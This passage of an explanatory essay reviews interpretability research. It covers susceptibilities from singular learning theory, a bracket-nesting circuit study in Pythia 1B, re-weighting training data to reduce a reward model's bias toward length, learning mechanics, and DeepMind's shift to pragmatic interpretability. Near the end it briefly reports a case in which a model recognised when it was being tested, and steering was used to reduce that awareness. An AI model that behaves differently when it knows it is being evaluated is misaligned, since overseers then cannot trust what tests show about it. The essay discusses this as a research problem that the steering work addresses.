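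In a language model with 3 million weights, *Structural Inference* (2025) found that the strongest pattern in the susceptibilities was associated with dividing text into words, and that another matched the induction circuit. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the method to Pythia 14M, with 780,000 measurements, and found responses to hundreds of patterns, from sentence endings to mathematical notation. Wang and Murfet note that half of the clusters matched features that SAEs had found in the larger Pythia 70M. Two very different methods therefore agree to a fair extent, which is some evidence that the results are not artefacts of either method.

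However, the theory describes tiny changes to the data and assumes that training behaves like Bayesian learning. The quickest test of whether its estimates are useful is to compare them with a known circuit or to retrain a network on re-weighted data.

### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made the first of these comparisons in a pretrained language model, Pythia 1B. They studied how it predicts the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. First they identified a circuit by disabling and replacing parts of the model, without using any measure from singular learning theory. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the blocks between them). When they removed the part of the activity that encodes which brackets are still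 open, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

Ji and colleagues then measured each component at all 154 published checkpoints. The first problem was that sampling with the usual settings moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the region around the trained network. They therefore restricted their samples to weight changes that left the predictions almost intact.

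They compared changes in each component's importance, meaning the effect of disabling it, with changes in two measures of the surrounding loss. One measure adds up the steepness in all directions. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in importance, but pairing each component's steepness with the typical importance across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend common to the whole model, which would not help anyone locate a circuit.

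The other measure counts the constrained directions, as the LLC is meant to do. Its changes were more specific to each component, and outside the circuit they had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance. Inside the circuit, where the measure was most needed, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose a component contributes sθ to the output, where θ is a weight trained to equal 1 and s is fixed. Changing θ costs

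½s²(θ − 1)²

There is one constrained direction, so the LLC is ½ whatever the value of s. Disabling the component sets θ to 0 and raises the loss by ½s², which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 50 when s is 10. A circuit whose parts are already in place can therefore become much more important during training without any change in the LLC.

The agreement also depended on the kind of text. At the end of training, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial strings. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text, but a monitor would have to work on natural text to be useful.

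Checkpoints also showed that some of the relevant information was present before training began. A probe could read the nesting depth from the untrained network quite accurately. The distance to the most recent open bracket was barely readable at first but became much more readable during training. Someone who probed only the finished model might have concluded that both came from training.

### Changing what a reward model learns

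In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to use susceptibilities on a practical problem. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. The preferred answer is often the longer one, so reward models tend to overvalue length and formatting. This shortcut fails when a short, plain answer is correct and a long, well-formatted one is wrong.

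The researchers trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on RM-Bench. This benchmark has easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer, and hard ones, where it favours the wrong answer. They measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each type. They then calculated a new weight for every pair,

new weight = 1 + α × s

where s measures how far extra weight on the pair would push the losses in the desired direction, and α sets the strength of the change. They asked for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones, and trained the model again. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

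| Test | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy comparisons | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Style matched | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard comparisons | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, so the retrained model relied much less on style. However, it was not a better judge overall. Its accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 36 points for chat but by only 0.3 for code.

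One side effect was that accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent for harmless requests, where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs little weight and had reversed the preferred answer in some of them. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight, the fall shrank from 44 points to 13. They had traced the failure to particular training data, and the intervention confirmed most of that explanation.

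The new weights also transferred to other models without any new measurements. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. A developer might therefore take measurements on a small model and use them for a larger one in the same family.

This gives some support to the view that developers must understand how representations form, because the method came from a theory of formation and changed what a network learned at a useful scale. But the researchers never identified how the model represents length, or when that representation appeared in training. They specified the change entirely in terms of test losses. They also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The changes to the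 data were far larger than the theory covers. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding.

SteerRM did about as well with less compute. It suppresses SAE features for formatting in the finished reward model, with no retraining, and its best reported gain on hard comparisons is 13.2 points, although on a different model. Measuring the susceptibilities for re-weighting took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, and the model then had to be fully retrained. For a known bias with a simple internal marker, inspecting the finished network is at present the better option. Re-weighting might work better for a fault that no single feature captures, but nobody has compared the two methods on such a fault.

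These are among the largest models on which anyone has tried these tools. According to Ji and colleagues, the largest language model previously studied this way was Pythia 6.9B, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). The experiment on the 27-billion-weight model used susceptibilities measured on its smaller relative. Even that model takes up only about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas the most advanced models take up terabytes. Bayazit and colleagues expect similar difficulties in using crosscoders to compare many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights.

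### Learning mechanics

All these methods begin with measurements of a particular network. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the training procedure and derives what any network trained in that way will do. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that explain motion from forces, and see the beginnings of it in five bodies of work:

- **Solvable settings:** simplified networks whose whole course of training follows from a few equations.
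- **Limits:** cases that become simpler as some quantity grows, such as networks with infinitely wide layers.
- **Empirical laws:** regular patterns in measurements, such as the steady fall in loss as models and datasets grow.
- **Theories of hyperparameters:** accounts of settings such as step size, which help developers to choose settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.
- **Universal behaviour:** phenomena that recur in different networks, including similar representations.

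Deep linear networks show how such a theory can predict formation. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, one after the other. It has to learn to multiply by s, which stands for the strength of some pattern in the data. Let u be the product ab, and let both weights start out equal and very small. With a loss of ½(s − u)², gradient descent in tiny steps changes u at the rate

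2u(s − u)

At first u grows slowly, because its rate of change is proportional to u. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value after about 1.04 units of time for a pattern of strength 4, and about 3.45 for one of strength 1. A network with a separate pair of weights for each pattern would therefore learn the patterns one at a time, strongest first, with a pause before each. If the stronger pattern were the background of a photograph and the weaker one the shape of the animal, the network would learn the background first.

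This predicts, before training, what will form and in what order. By Biderman and colleagues' standard, that is a better sign of understanding than a record of checkpoints. But it works because someone supplied the list of patterns and their strengths, and nobody has such a list for the text that language models learn from. Simon and colleagues say that real data have resisted simple description.

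Critics can fairly say that learning mechanics offers little yet on the structure of data, which matters most for telling a shortcut from the intended rule. Laws for loss and methods for transferring settings do help developers train large models, so the related complaint that learning mechanics offers little on frontier models is only partly right. But these laws and methods concern how well training goes on average, which is the kind of thing learning mechanics aims to predict. They do not predict which of two equally accurate rules a model will learn. Simon and colleagues list tools for designing datasets and firm foundations for AI safety among their goals, so they do not claim to have them yet.

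They expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, much as physics supports biology. For that to help with unfamiliar data, the two fields would have to be combined in a theory that predicts the formation of particular mechanisms in networks trained on real data. Work on induction heads is probably the closest to this so far.

### The turn to practical goals

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had tried to reverse-engineer networks completely, has made that goal a lower priority. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a proxy task on current models, and judges each method by whether it helps with that task.

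Nanda's example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team changed the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. Good behaviour in a test is less informative when a model recognises the test. A simple steering method worked better than more complex ones, and the team did not need to know how the awareness had formed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the Google DeepMind team, takes this case as its model and argues that the practical approach has already proved more promising.

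This decision is some evidence about feasibility, because the team had set out to explain networks completely. Nanda had also led the work on grokking in modular addition and helped write the original paper on induction heads, which are two of the clearest accounts of how representations form, so he is unlikely to have underrated the approach through ignorance.

But the Google DeepMind team could have set aside the very ambitious goal of completely explaining trained networks without believing it impossible. The team was choosing the problems that it considers most important for making advanced AI go well, and on which its own skills would help most. Explaining why a model learned one particular shortcut would be a much smaller task, and developing a theory of how training usually proceeds would be a different one. The team has not shown that either task is infeasible. Nor has anyone shown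 that either is feasible for a frontier model, where researchers would have to find the competing rules before they could study how any of them formed.
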